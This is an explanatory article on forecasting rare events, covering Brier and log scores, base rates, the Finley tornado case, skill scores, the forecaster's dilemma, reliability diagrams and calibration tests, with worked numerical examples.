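# Track records and calibration for forecasts of rare events

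## What a probabilistic forecast is and what record it leaves

A probabilistic forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. Examples are "a 30% chance of rain in Boston tomorrow" and "a 2% chance that this company will default on its bonds before the end of next year". The forecaster may be a person, a computer model, or a group whose estimates are averaged. The practice began with the weather. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists flood risk, epidemics, renewable energy and financial risk among the subjects on which forecasters now routinely publish probabilities.

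A single probabilistic forecast is hard to judge. A flat forecast of rain tomorrow can be marked right or wrong by tomorrow night, but a forecast that gives an event a 1% chance allows for both outcomes, and neither proves much. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, reports the common complaint that "probability forecasts are never wrong". The usual answer is to compare many forecasts from the same source with what happened. This works only if someone can later establish whether the event in each forecast took place.

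### The parts of a scorable forecast

"A serious AI accident may come soon" fails that requirement. "May" fits any probability above zero, "soon" fits almost any date, and two people can disagree about whether the same accident was "serious". The table compares the sentence with a version whose outcome a stranger could determine. The 2% and the other details are invented for illustration.

| Part | Vague sentence | Scorable version |
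|---|---|---|
| Event | "AI accident" | A crash on a US public road of a car whose automated system was doing all the driving |
| Threshold | "serious" | At least three people die within 30 days |
| Deadline | "soon" | The crash happens between January 1 and December 31, 2027 |
| Source that settles it | none | Crash data from the US road-safety regulator or, failing that, the police report |
| Probability | "may" | 2% |
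| Time stamp | none | Stated on October 7, 2026 |

The time stamp is the easiest part to forget. A 2% forecast of a crash this year means something different on January 1, with the whole year ahead, than on December 30, when only two days remain and the forecaster knows what happened on the other 363. If the forecaster later moves to 4%, the record must keep the first entry and add a second with its own date.

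Forecasting sites have turned these requirements into house rules. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, provide for the case where that source stops publishing, and state the period in the question itself. It also recommends a test, credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of whether a clairvoyant who could see the whole future would be able to tell you if the criteria were met. One of its examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a goal and how to tell whether it was supplied. Metaculus suggests replacing such a broad question with several narrow ones, but these leave out part of the original concern. The scorable question in the table, for example, is about car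 crashes, which are only a small part of what someone worried about AI accidents in general has in mind.

A forecast can have a threshold and a deadline and still be hard to resolve. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was still unclear near the end of 2021 who had won, because the bet defined neither "regularly sells" nor "restaurant", and the matter went to an arbiter. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that long-range forecasts are more prone to this problem because they often concern technologies or circumstances that the forecaster cannot yet describe well.

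A question's author also chooses whether it is about what an agency will announce or about what will actually happen, with the agency's report serving only as evidence. Unless the author says otherwise, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* assumes the question is about what will actually happen and asks for fallback sources. This choice can decide the answer for a rare event, because if the only crash is missing from a database, a question about what the database shows resolves to no instead of yes.

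Forecasters call the settling of a question its resolution. A question can resolve as yes, no, or annulled. It is annulled when its criteria turn out not to fit what happened or when no usable source exists, and it then gets no score.

### Base rates, rare events and track records

The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, per question, per year or per trial. If 6 of 300 comparable past questions resolved as yes, the base rate is 2% per question. For scoring purposes, an event is rare when its probability per question is a few percent or less.

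A base rate depends on the length of time it covers. An event with a steady 2% chance each year has about an 18% chance of happening at least once in ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so it is rare in a one-year question but not in a ten-year one. The base rate also comes from past cases that the forecaster has judged comparable, and nobody knows until afterwards whether the period being forecast will resemble them.

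A track record is the full list of a forecaster's past forecasts with their outcomes, and the statistics computed from it. A few remembered successes are not a track record, because the reader can't see what else the forecaster said. The list also shows what the questions were, and without that an average score is hard to interpret. For example, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a geopolitical forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A good score on questions like that one is some evidence that the forecaster understands regional politics, but weaker evidence that they can forecast earthquakes.

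### Calibration and discrimination

A track record can be good in two separate ways. One is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 2% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2% chance happen. The other is discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

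A forecaster can have either one without the other. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 1,000 questions, of which 20 resolve as yes, a base rate of 2%. Forecaster A knows only the base rate and says 2% every time. Forecaster B can tell riskier cases from safer ones but gives probabilities that are all three times too high.

| Forecaster | Questions | Stated probability | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
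|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 2% |
| B, riskier cases | 200 | 24% | 16 | 8% |
| B, safer cases | 800 | 1.5% | 4 | 0.5% |

A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so A's forecasts don't help a reader tell which of the 1,000 cases to worry about. B is badly calibrated, but 16 of the 20 events fell among the 200 cases that B marked as riskier. A reader who knew that B overstated every probability threefold could divide each figure by three and have forecasts that are both calibrated and informative. Rescaling would not make A's forecasts informative, because they don't distinguish between cases.

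The founding paper of the field, Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), includes a real forecaster with B's problem. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 7% of the forecasts below 20%, and after only half of those at 80% or above. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones, but the highest probabilities were far too high. Brier advised keeping the forecaster's judgment and adjusting the probability scale.

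Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not a single forecast, and assessing it requires knowing the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it "a joint property of the forecasts and the events". They contrast it with sharpness, which depends only on the forecasts. For yes/no questions, sharpness means how close the stated probabilities are to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who answers every question with 0% or 100% is as sharp as possible but may be wrong every time, so sharpness is different from discrimination, though people sometimes confuse the two.

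### The Brier score and the log score

A score turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the event happens and *y* = 0 if it does not. The two scores in widest use are:

- Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²
- Log score = −ln *p* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

The score for a whole record is the average over all questions, and lower is better. The Brier score comes from the 1950 paper. The log score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1952 paper *Rational Decisions* (reprinted in 1992), which proposed a method "for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates".

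If an event forecast at 2% does not happen, the forecast's Brier score is 0.02² = 0.0004 and its log score is −ln 0.98, or about 0.020. If the event does happen, the Brier score is 0.98² = 0.9604 and the log score is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit.

Published figures do not all follow these conventions. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, which gives twice the figure above and a range from 0 to 2. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open does the same. In its worked example, which the online guide *Scoring and Calibration* quotes, a 70% forecast that comes true scores 0.18, where the formula above gives 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign, so that higher is better. A reader comparing two records has to check which version each one uses.

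Brier's aim was to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from writing down whatever would score well in place of what they thought. A score achieves this if it is proper, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability actually believed. If every other report does worse, the score is strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. By the forecaster's own lights, the event happens with probability *q* and costs (1 − *p*)², and otherwise the cost is *p*²:

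*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not contain *p*, so the forecaster's report does not affect it. The term before it is a square, which reaches its minimum of zero only when *p* = *q*. Only honest reporting therefore minimizes the expected score. The expected log score, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also lowest only when *p* = *q*.

Some natural scores fail the test, such as the distance between *p* and *y* without the square. The expected penalty is then *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*, which grows with *p* whenever *q* is below one half. A forecaster who believes the probability is 2% would expect a penalty of 0.0392 for forecasting 2% but only 0.02 for forecasting 0%. Under this rule, forecasters who wanted a good score would give every rare event a probability of 0%.

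Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same forecaster expects a score of 0.0196 for honestly reporting 2%, 0.0200 for reporting 0%, and 0.0260 for reporting 10%. The honest report has the best expected score, but its advantage over 0% is only 0.0004, which may help explain why average scores work poorly for rare events.

A proper score gives forecasters an incentive to report their beliefs honestly, but it does not make those beliefs more accurate. It also does not settle how forecasters should be ranked. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In addition, a single average score mixes calibration with discrimination. In the example above, A's Brier score of 0.0196 is better than B's 0.0239, even though B knows more, because B's exaggerated probabilities worsen the score by more than B's knowledge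 improves it. If B's probabilities were divided by three, B's score would fall to 0.0187, which is better than A's.

### What a single outcome can settle

An event given a 2% chance can happen even if the forecast was right, since events with a true probability of 2% happen one time in fifty. If a forecaster makes fifty independent forecasts of 2%, all of them exactly right, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the events will occur (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A critic could mistake that event for a forecasting error.

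A single outcome still provides some evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster said 2% and a rival said 20%. If the event happens, it was ten times as likely under the rival's forecast, so a reader should move some way towards the rival. How far depends on what the reader thought of the two beforehand. Usually the event doesn't happen, and the reader learns much less. The probability of that outcome was 98% under the first forecast and 80% under the rival's, a ratio of about 1.2. If the rival had said 0.1% instead, the ratio would be only 1.02 in the rival's favour. Telling such forecasters apart takes many questions.

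Unlike a forecast of a small probability, a forecast of exactly 0% is proved false if the event happens, because it rules the event out. The log score, −ln *p*, grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so the penalty is infinite, and no number of good forecasts afterwards can bring the average back down. The Brier score is 1, only slightly worse than the 0.9604 for a 2% forecast of the same event. The same is true of a forecast of 100% when the event does not happen.

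Brier warned forecasters against this kind of false certainty. He wrote that anyone who hoped to beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, was "fooling nobody but himself". Rounding can also create false certainty, since a published "0%" may have been 0.4%. If the event happens, the log score for 0.4% is about 5.5, which is bad, but a long record can recover from it, whereas the score for 0% is infinite. The record therefore has to keep the forecaster's original probability, not the one rounded for display.

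## Why average scores say little about rare events

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps experimented with tornado forecasting by stating twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured a tornado, usually over an eight-hour period. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how critics exposed the flaws in that figure within six months.

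### The accuracy paradox

Finley's results fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

He was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680), or 96.6% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes a letter to *Science* that made the same point: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season". When an event is rare, a forecaster with no skill can have a higher percentage correct than a forecaster with some skill, which is now known as the accuracy paradox.

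The paradox arises because the 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado", most of them easy, swamp everything else. Two common measures leave them out:

- Hit rate: the share of events that the forecaster predicted, here 28 of 51, or 55%
- False alarm ratio: the share of "yes" forecasts after which no event followed, here 72 of 100, or 72%

The forecaster who always says "no tornado" has a hit rate of zero, where hit rate means the share of tornadoes that were forecast. Ebert and Milne also list "hit rate" as a term for the overall percentage correct, so readers need to check which meaning a published record uses.

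Gilbert wanted a single score that excluded lucky hits. He started with hits as a share of all cases in which a tornado was forecast or occurred, which was 28 of 123, or 0.228. He then calculated how many hits Finley's 100 "tornado" forecasts would have scored if made at random, which was about 1.8 (100 × 51/2,803). Subtracting this from the numerator and denominator gives 26.2/121.2, or 0.216. Finley therefore had skill, with about 15 times as many hits as random guessing would produce.

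The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster made a fraction *i* of the predictions and a random guesser made the rest. If the guesser says "tornado" a fraction *r* of the time, the hit rate is *i* + (1 − *i*)*r*, and the share of tornado-free cases with a false alarm is (1 − *i*)*r*. Subtracting the false-alarm share from the hit rate leaves *i*. For Finley's forecasts, *i* is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523.

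Gilbert's measure and Peirce's differ so much because Gilbert's counts a miss and a false alarm equally, while Peirce's gives one miss the weight of 54 false alarms. Each missed tornado lowers the Peirce score by 1/51, and each false alarm lowers it by only 1/2,752. Ebert and Milne prefer Peirce's score partly because it penalizes misses more, since failing to predict a severe event is usually the worse mistake. But the figure of 54 comes from the base rate, not from the damage tornadoes do or the cost of a warning. A forecaster seeking the best possible Peirce score would announce a tornado whenever its probability was above 1.8%.

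### Brier and log scores at low probabilities

The problem remains when forecasters give probabilities instead of "yes" or "no". If 1% of questions resolve as yes, a forecaster who always says 0% has an average Brier score of 0.0100, and one who always says 1%, which is exactly right, has 0.0099. The scores are so close because nearly all of the penalty comes from the events, so the average mostly reflects how many events happened. Over 100 questions with one event, the forecaster who says 1% has a total penalty of 0.99, of which 0.98 comes from that event.

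Even knowing a lot about which cases are riskier makes little difference to a forecaster's Brier score. Suppose that 10,000 questions include 100 events, and a forecaster picks out 1,000 riskier cases that contain 80 of them. The forecaster gives each group the correct probability, 8% for the riskier cases and 0.22% for the others. These forecasts would be very useful to anyone deciding where to send inspectors, but compared with forecasting 1% for every question, they improve the Brier score by only 5.5%, from 0.0099 to 0.0094. The log score improves by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.042.

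The log score responds more strongly to differences between small probabilities because it depends on their ratio, while the Brier score depends on the difference between them. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. The expected gap between their scores is 0.000081 on the Brier score and about 0.014 on the log score (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). The second gap is over 170 times the first, but this ratio exaggerates the log score's advantage, because log scores also vary much more from question to question. Divided by the standard deviation of the score difference on a single question, the gap is 0.045 for the Brier score and 0.061 for the log score, so the log score is only about a third better at separating the two forecasters.

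With few events, the choice of score may not matter. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared two forecasts for a map of 10,000 cells. One gave each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gave 0.033%. Under either score, they could prefer the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells had an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 did. With 2 to 12, they could not prefer either forecast.

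The two scores differ more in which errors they penalize lightly. For a given true probability, the expected Brier penalty depends only on how far the forecast is from that probability, so a forecast of 0% scores better on average than any forecast of more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1%, for example, a forecast of 0% does better than one of 0.21%. Serafini and colleagues used 0.1% as their example because it is close to the probability estimated for a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009.

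Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score for this reason. In his main example, an event happens one time in ten, and a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 25%. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster because it rules out something that happens fairly often. The log score gives it an infinite penalty. He admits that his argument rests on intuition, and a forecast of 10%, the true frequency, would beat both under either score. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, gave a theoretical argument for the Brier score by showing that it is the only score, up to a change of scale, with four properties he considered desirable.

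A practical objection to the log score is that one surprise can dominate a record. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 100 events, one of which happens, gets a total penalty of about 5.6. If another event happens after the same forecaster gave it 0.01%, it adds 9.2, more than the first 100 combined. Even a mistyped 0% can permanently ruin a record, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens.

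*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that the log score is no longer proper if its penalty is capped by treating any probability below, say, 0.1% as 0.1%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2% expects a penalty of 0.0144 for saying so and only 0.0138 for saying 0%. Saying 0% also has the lower expected penalty for every other belief below about 0.27%, so the cap encourages false certainty about the rare events that the log score was supposed to handle well. It is better to refuse forecasts below 0.1%, because anyone whose belief is above that limit still minimizes their expected penalty by reporting it truthfully.

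For rare events with serious consequences, the log score is usually better than the Brier score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) favors it for forecasts of drought in the UK. The Brier score is good enough if a reader would act the same way at a probability of 0.1% as at 1%. Whichever score they use, forecasters should publish their largest single penalties next to the average, so readers can see whether one event accounts for most of it.

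### Skill scores and the choice of reference

A Brier score of 0.0094 means little to a reader who doesn't know the base rate. A skill score provides the comparison by measuring improvement over a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ reference forecast's average score)

The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who does only as well as the reference forecast, and negative for one who does worse. If the reference is the base rate of 1%, the forecaster who found 80 of the 100 events among a tenth of the cases scores 0.055.

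A skill score depends on knowing the base rate, which for rare events is often estimated from a handful of past cases. Suppose the true rate is 1% but the reference forecast is 3%. The reference then has an expected Brier score of 0.0103, and someone who says 1% every time gets a skill score of 3.9% without distinguishing between cases at all. A reader could easily mistake that score for an ability to spot risky cases.

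Taking the base rate from the same questions being scored also causes problems. With 100 questions and a true rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that no event happens. The reference forecast is then 0% and its Brier score is a perfect 0, so calculating the skill score requires dividing by zero. If three events happen, the reference becomes 3% in hindsight, and a forecaster who correctly said 1% gets a skill score of −1.4%. Evaluators should therefore fix the reference forecast before the outcomes are known and report the skill score for several plausible base rates.

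Serafini and colleagues found a worse problem in the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used to rank earthquake models. The score treats forecasts as bets against one another, so each model's result depends on the other models' forecasts. When the true probability is 0.1% and the reference model says 0.4%, a forecast of 0% has the best expected score. An ordinary skill score with a fixed reference avoids this distortion when everyone answers the same questions, because it divides every forecaster's average by the same number.

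### Measures that degenerate as events get rarer

Two forecasters may also face events of different rarity. If a weather service uses one model to forecast days of heavy rain and days of record-breaking rain, its hit rate will usually be much lower for the record-breaking days. *Extremal Dependence Indices* explains that as the definition of an event becomes stricter, the hits, misses and false alarms in the two-by-two table all shrink towards zero, but at different rates. Many summary measures end up at zero or infinity whether the forecasts are good or bad.

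The statistician Christopher Ferro proposed a way to model how the table changes, summarized on the site of the Australian weather research centre CAWCR. In his method, an event occurs when some quantity, such as rainfall, exceeds a threshold, and the service issues a warning when its forecast of that quantity exceeds a second threshold. If the thresholds are set so that events and warnings both occur with probability *p*, then under mild conditions, when *p* is small, the probability of a hit is close to κ*p*^(1/η) and the hit rate is close to κ*p*^(1/η − 1). Here κ and η describe how closely extreme forecasts go with extreme outcomes.

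The table below applies the formula with κ = 1 and η = 0.75, values invented for illustration. Gilbert's chance-corrected measure is now called the equitable threat score. The odds ratio is the odds of an event after a warning divided by the odds when there was no warning.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Hits compared with random warnings | Equitable threat score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 4.6 times as many | 0.25 | 14 |
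| 1% | 22% | 22 times as many | 0.12 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 times as many | 0.05 | 123 |

The relation between forecasts and outcomes is the same in every row, but the hit rate and the threat score make the system look as if it is getting worse, while the odds ratio makes it look as if it is getting much better. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues warn in *The extreme dependency score* that the threat score's fall toward zero gives the false impression that nobody can forecast rare events with skill. A large odds ratio is just as easy to misread. Finley's was about 45, which CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* interprets as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. In fact, 28 of his tornado forecasts were hits and 72 were false alarms.

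Ferro proposes estimating κ and η from moderately extreme cases, where there are more data, and then calculating the table for rarer ones. The analyst has to choose where "moderately extreme" begins. A lower threshold brings in more data but makes the formula less accurate. The method also requires a continuous scale, such as millimetres of rain, so it doesn't help with questions such as whether two countries will go to war.

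Stephenson and colleagues offered a simpler alternative, the extreme dependency score. It equals 2 ln *p* ÷ ln *h* − 1, where *h* is the share of all cases that are hits. The score is 0.5 in every row of the table. But the formula does not include false alarms, so a service that issued a warning every day would get a perfect 1. The score is useful only when the number of warnings is kept close to the number of events.

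### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why it is a bad idea to judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened. If a yes/no forecast is scored only when the event happens, its Brier score is always (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the forecast probability. Lower scores are better, so the best forecast is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who forecast disaster with certainty every year would get a perfect score, because the false alarms would not be counted.

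The same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that were partly predictable and averaged zero. One forecaster knew the predictable part and stated the correct distribution. Another knew only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average log scores, where lower is better.

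| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. When an outcome is only partly predictable, a correct forecast usually lies closer to the average than an extreme outcome does. In this simulation, when the outcome was 3, the best forecaster's central estimate averaged only 1. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise points out that calibrated forecasts look too cautious when judged only on extreme outcomes. The effect disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts most of the extremes too.

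After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Whether or not their public statements were at fault, the earthquake alone could not show that a probability of about 0.1% had been wrong.

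Grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome avoids the dilemma, because each group then includes the occasions after which nothing happened. Another solution is a weighted proper score, which emphasizes extremes but still covers every case. One version sets a threshold in advance. If the outcome exceeds it, the score depends on the probability given to an outcome of that size; if not, it depends only on the probability given to staying below the threshold. With such scores, Lerch and colleagues again found that the extremist ranked last. But weighting generally gave them no more power to detect the better forecaster than ordinary scores did, so it removes the bias but doesn't make up for a lack of data.

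### A limit on scoring the tails

Some forecasts give probabilities for a whole range of outcomes, such as how many people the next earthquake will kill. The tail of such a forecast is the part that gives the probabilities of the worst outcomes. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that two forecasts can have completely different tails and still have almost the same expected score. Under some technical conditions, this holds for every proper score, including scores weighted towards extremes.

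The proof mixes the true distribution with a very small share of one that has a heavier tail. As that share shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches the best possible score. But however small the share, the heavier-tailed distribution contributes most of the mixture's probability beyond a high enough threshold.

For example, suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of a loss above 30 is about 1 in 10 trillion. A rival forecaster mixes this distribution with a second one, in which the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1, and gives the second a weight of one in a million. The rival's probability of a loss above 30 is nearly 12,000 times too high. Yet the rival's expected log score is at most a millionth of a nat worse than the true distribution's. In the earlier example, the gap between forecasts of 1% and 0.1% was 0.014 nats.

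Scores can still be useful for rare events despite the theorem. For the question of whether losses will exceed 30, the correct probability still gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, though the difference may be far too small to detect in practice. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need something less extreme than the shape of the tail, such as a high quantile (a level that losses exceed, say, 1% of the time), and scores can assess that. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even a suitable score may need a very large sample.

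## How calibration is checked

The simplest check of calibration is to add up a forecaster's stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. The total is the number of events the forecaster expected, so the two numbers should be close if the forecasts are calibrated. They will rarely match exactly, because the number of events that happen varies by chance. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of that number is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability of each event.

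Forecaster B from the earlier example, whose probabilities were all three times too high, fails this check badly. B's forecasts add up to 60 expected events (200 × 24% plus 800 × 1.5%), with a standard deviation of about 7, but only 20 happened. Forecaster A said 2% every time, which adds up to 20 expected events and matches the number that happened.

The count should cover every question whose deadline has passed, and no others. Bright Line Watch, a research project that surveys political scientists and the public about US democracy, runs a set of questions on Metaculus about whether events such as mass pardons will happen in 2025–2026. A question can resolve as yes on any day, but it can resolve as no only at the end of 2026, unless the event becomes impossible before then. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events had happened by the summer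 of 2026. A check of only the resolved questions at that point would have included only events that happened, so any forecast below 100% would have looked too low.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose forecaster C gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 events and 9% to each of another 100. C expects 1 event in the first group and 9 in the second, or 10 in total. Ten events happen, but 9 are in the first group and 1 is in the second. The total matches the forecast even though C's probabilities were far too low for the first group and far too high for the second.

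### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram can show errors that cancel out in the total. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of forecast events that happened on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated forecaster lie on or near the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the forecaster's probabilities in that bin were too high.

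The usual bins are ten percentage points wide, too wide for rare events. All of C's forecasts fall into the 0% to 10% bin, and the bin's single point lies exactly on the diagonal, so C appears perfectly calibrated. Splitting the bin at 1% reveals the miscalibration.

| Bin | Forecasts | Average forecast | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 1,100 | 0.9% | 10 | 0.9% |
| 0–1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 0.9% |
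| 1–10% | 100 | 9% | 1 | 1% |

Even with the narrower bins, an ordinary plot would hide the first error, because the gap between 0.1% and 0.9% is only about as wide as a dot. The axes need a logarithmic scale, which makes the step from 0.1% to 1% as long as the step from 1% to 10%. The bin edges could be 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. If the record also includes probabilities near 100%, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), spreads out both ends. On that scale, going from 0.1% to 1% is as big a change as going from 50% to 91%.

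Neither scale can show 0%, so forecasts of exactly 0% need a separate bin, and bins in which no events occurred need a label giving the number of forecasts. Narrow bins also need a lot of data. For example, 2,500 forecasts averaging 0.2% imply only five expected events.

The choice of bins can change a calibration diagram drastically, even when events are common. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams looked very different, although the forecasts and outcomes were the same.

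### Consistency bars

A point can lie off the diagonal because the forecaster is miscalibrated or because of chance. Consistency bars, which Bröcker and Smith proposed in 2007, show how much scatter chance alone would produce. The analyst assumes that every forecast probability is correct, simulates the outcomes thousands of times, and draws a bar covering, for example, the middle 90% of the simulated frequencies in each bin.

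The bar for 100 forecasts of 1% runs from 0 to 3 events (0% to 3%), and for 1,000 such forecasts it runs from 5 to 15 events (0.5% to 1.5%). C's forecasts clearly fail. The bar for 1,000 forecasts of 0.1% runs from 0 to 3 events, but 9 happened. The bar for 100 forecasts of 9% runs from 5 to 14 events, but only 1 happened.

Each bar applies to a single bin. In a diagram with ten bins and 90% bars, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has up to a 65% chance of at least one point falling outside its bar (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so one such point is weak evidence of miscalibration.

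The simulation also assumes that the outcomes are independent, but disasters often are not. Suppose 100 forecasts of 1% cover ten groups of ten banks, and the banks in each group either all fail or all survive. A calibrated forecaster then has a 10% chance of seeing ten or more failures, well outside the bar of 0 to 3. If the banks were independent, the chance of landing outside the bar would be only 2%.

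### The CORP method

Dimitriadis and colleagues replaced hand-chosen bins with bins computed from the data, using a method they call CORP. The method assumes only that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as events with lower ones. Statisticians call fitting a curve under this assumption isotonic regression.

The procedure is simple enough to do by hand. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and marks each one 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Wherever a number is higher than the one after it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it keeps pooling neighbours this way until the numbers never fall. Here are ten invented forecasts.

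| Stated probability | Outcome | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% |
| 3% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 1 | 25% |
| 8% | 0 | 25% |
| 10% | 0 | 25% |
| 20% | 0 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 1 | 100% |

The event at 5% comes before three non-events, so the procedure averages it with them one at a time, which gives 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The event at 30% and the non-event at 40% average to 1/2. The CORP diagram plots the last column against the first, and each run of equal values acts as a bin.

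The same numbers can be used to split the Brier score into three parts. The forecaster scored 0.177. The pooled probabilities would have scored 0.125, and a constant forecast of the 30% base rate would have scored 0.210.

- Miscalibration is 0.177 − 0.125 = 0.052, the amount the forecaster lost by stating the wrong numbers.
- Discrimination is 0.210 − 0.125 = 0.085, the amount gained by ranking the cases well.
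- Uncertainty is 0.210, which depends only on how often the events happened.

The score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) extends this split to forecasts of quantities.

The rain forecasts for Niamey show why the split is useful. The European weather centre's ensemble, which runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, had a Brier score of 0.266. That is worse than both the 0.244 for always stating the base rate and the 0.234 for a reference forecast built from past rainfall. The ensemble had better discrimination than the reference forecast (0.044 against 0.032), but, as with forecaster B, its greater miscalibration (0.066 against 0.022) more than cancelled out that advantage.

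In a small sample, the pooled probabilities are not good forecasts, so the table doesn't show that events given 3% never happen or that events given 60% always do. Small samples also inflate the miscalibration term. It can't be negative, so chance pushes it up even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. For 100 forecasts of 1% where the true probability is 1%, it averages about 0.0001, the same as the penalty for always saying 2% when the truth is 1%. An analyst should compare the miscalibration term with its values in simulations of a calibrated forecaster.

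### Checking a record repeatedly

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate wrongly rejects a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time, but only if the analyst decides in advance when to run it. People who follow a forecaster tend to check the record again after every surprise. Each check adds another opportunity for a false rejection, and someone who keeps testing a growing record will eventually reject even a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

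*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. Halfway through, she notices a strong bias. She can't run the ordinary test on the data so far, because the data prompted her to stop. If she waits, a bias in the other direction could cancel the first one by the end of the year. Arnold and colleagues found such effects in real weather forecasts.

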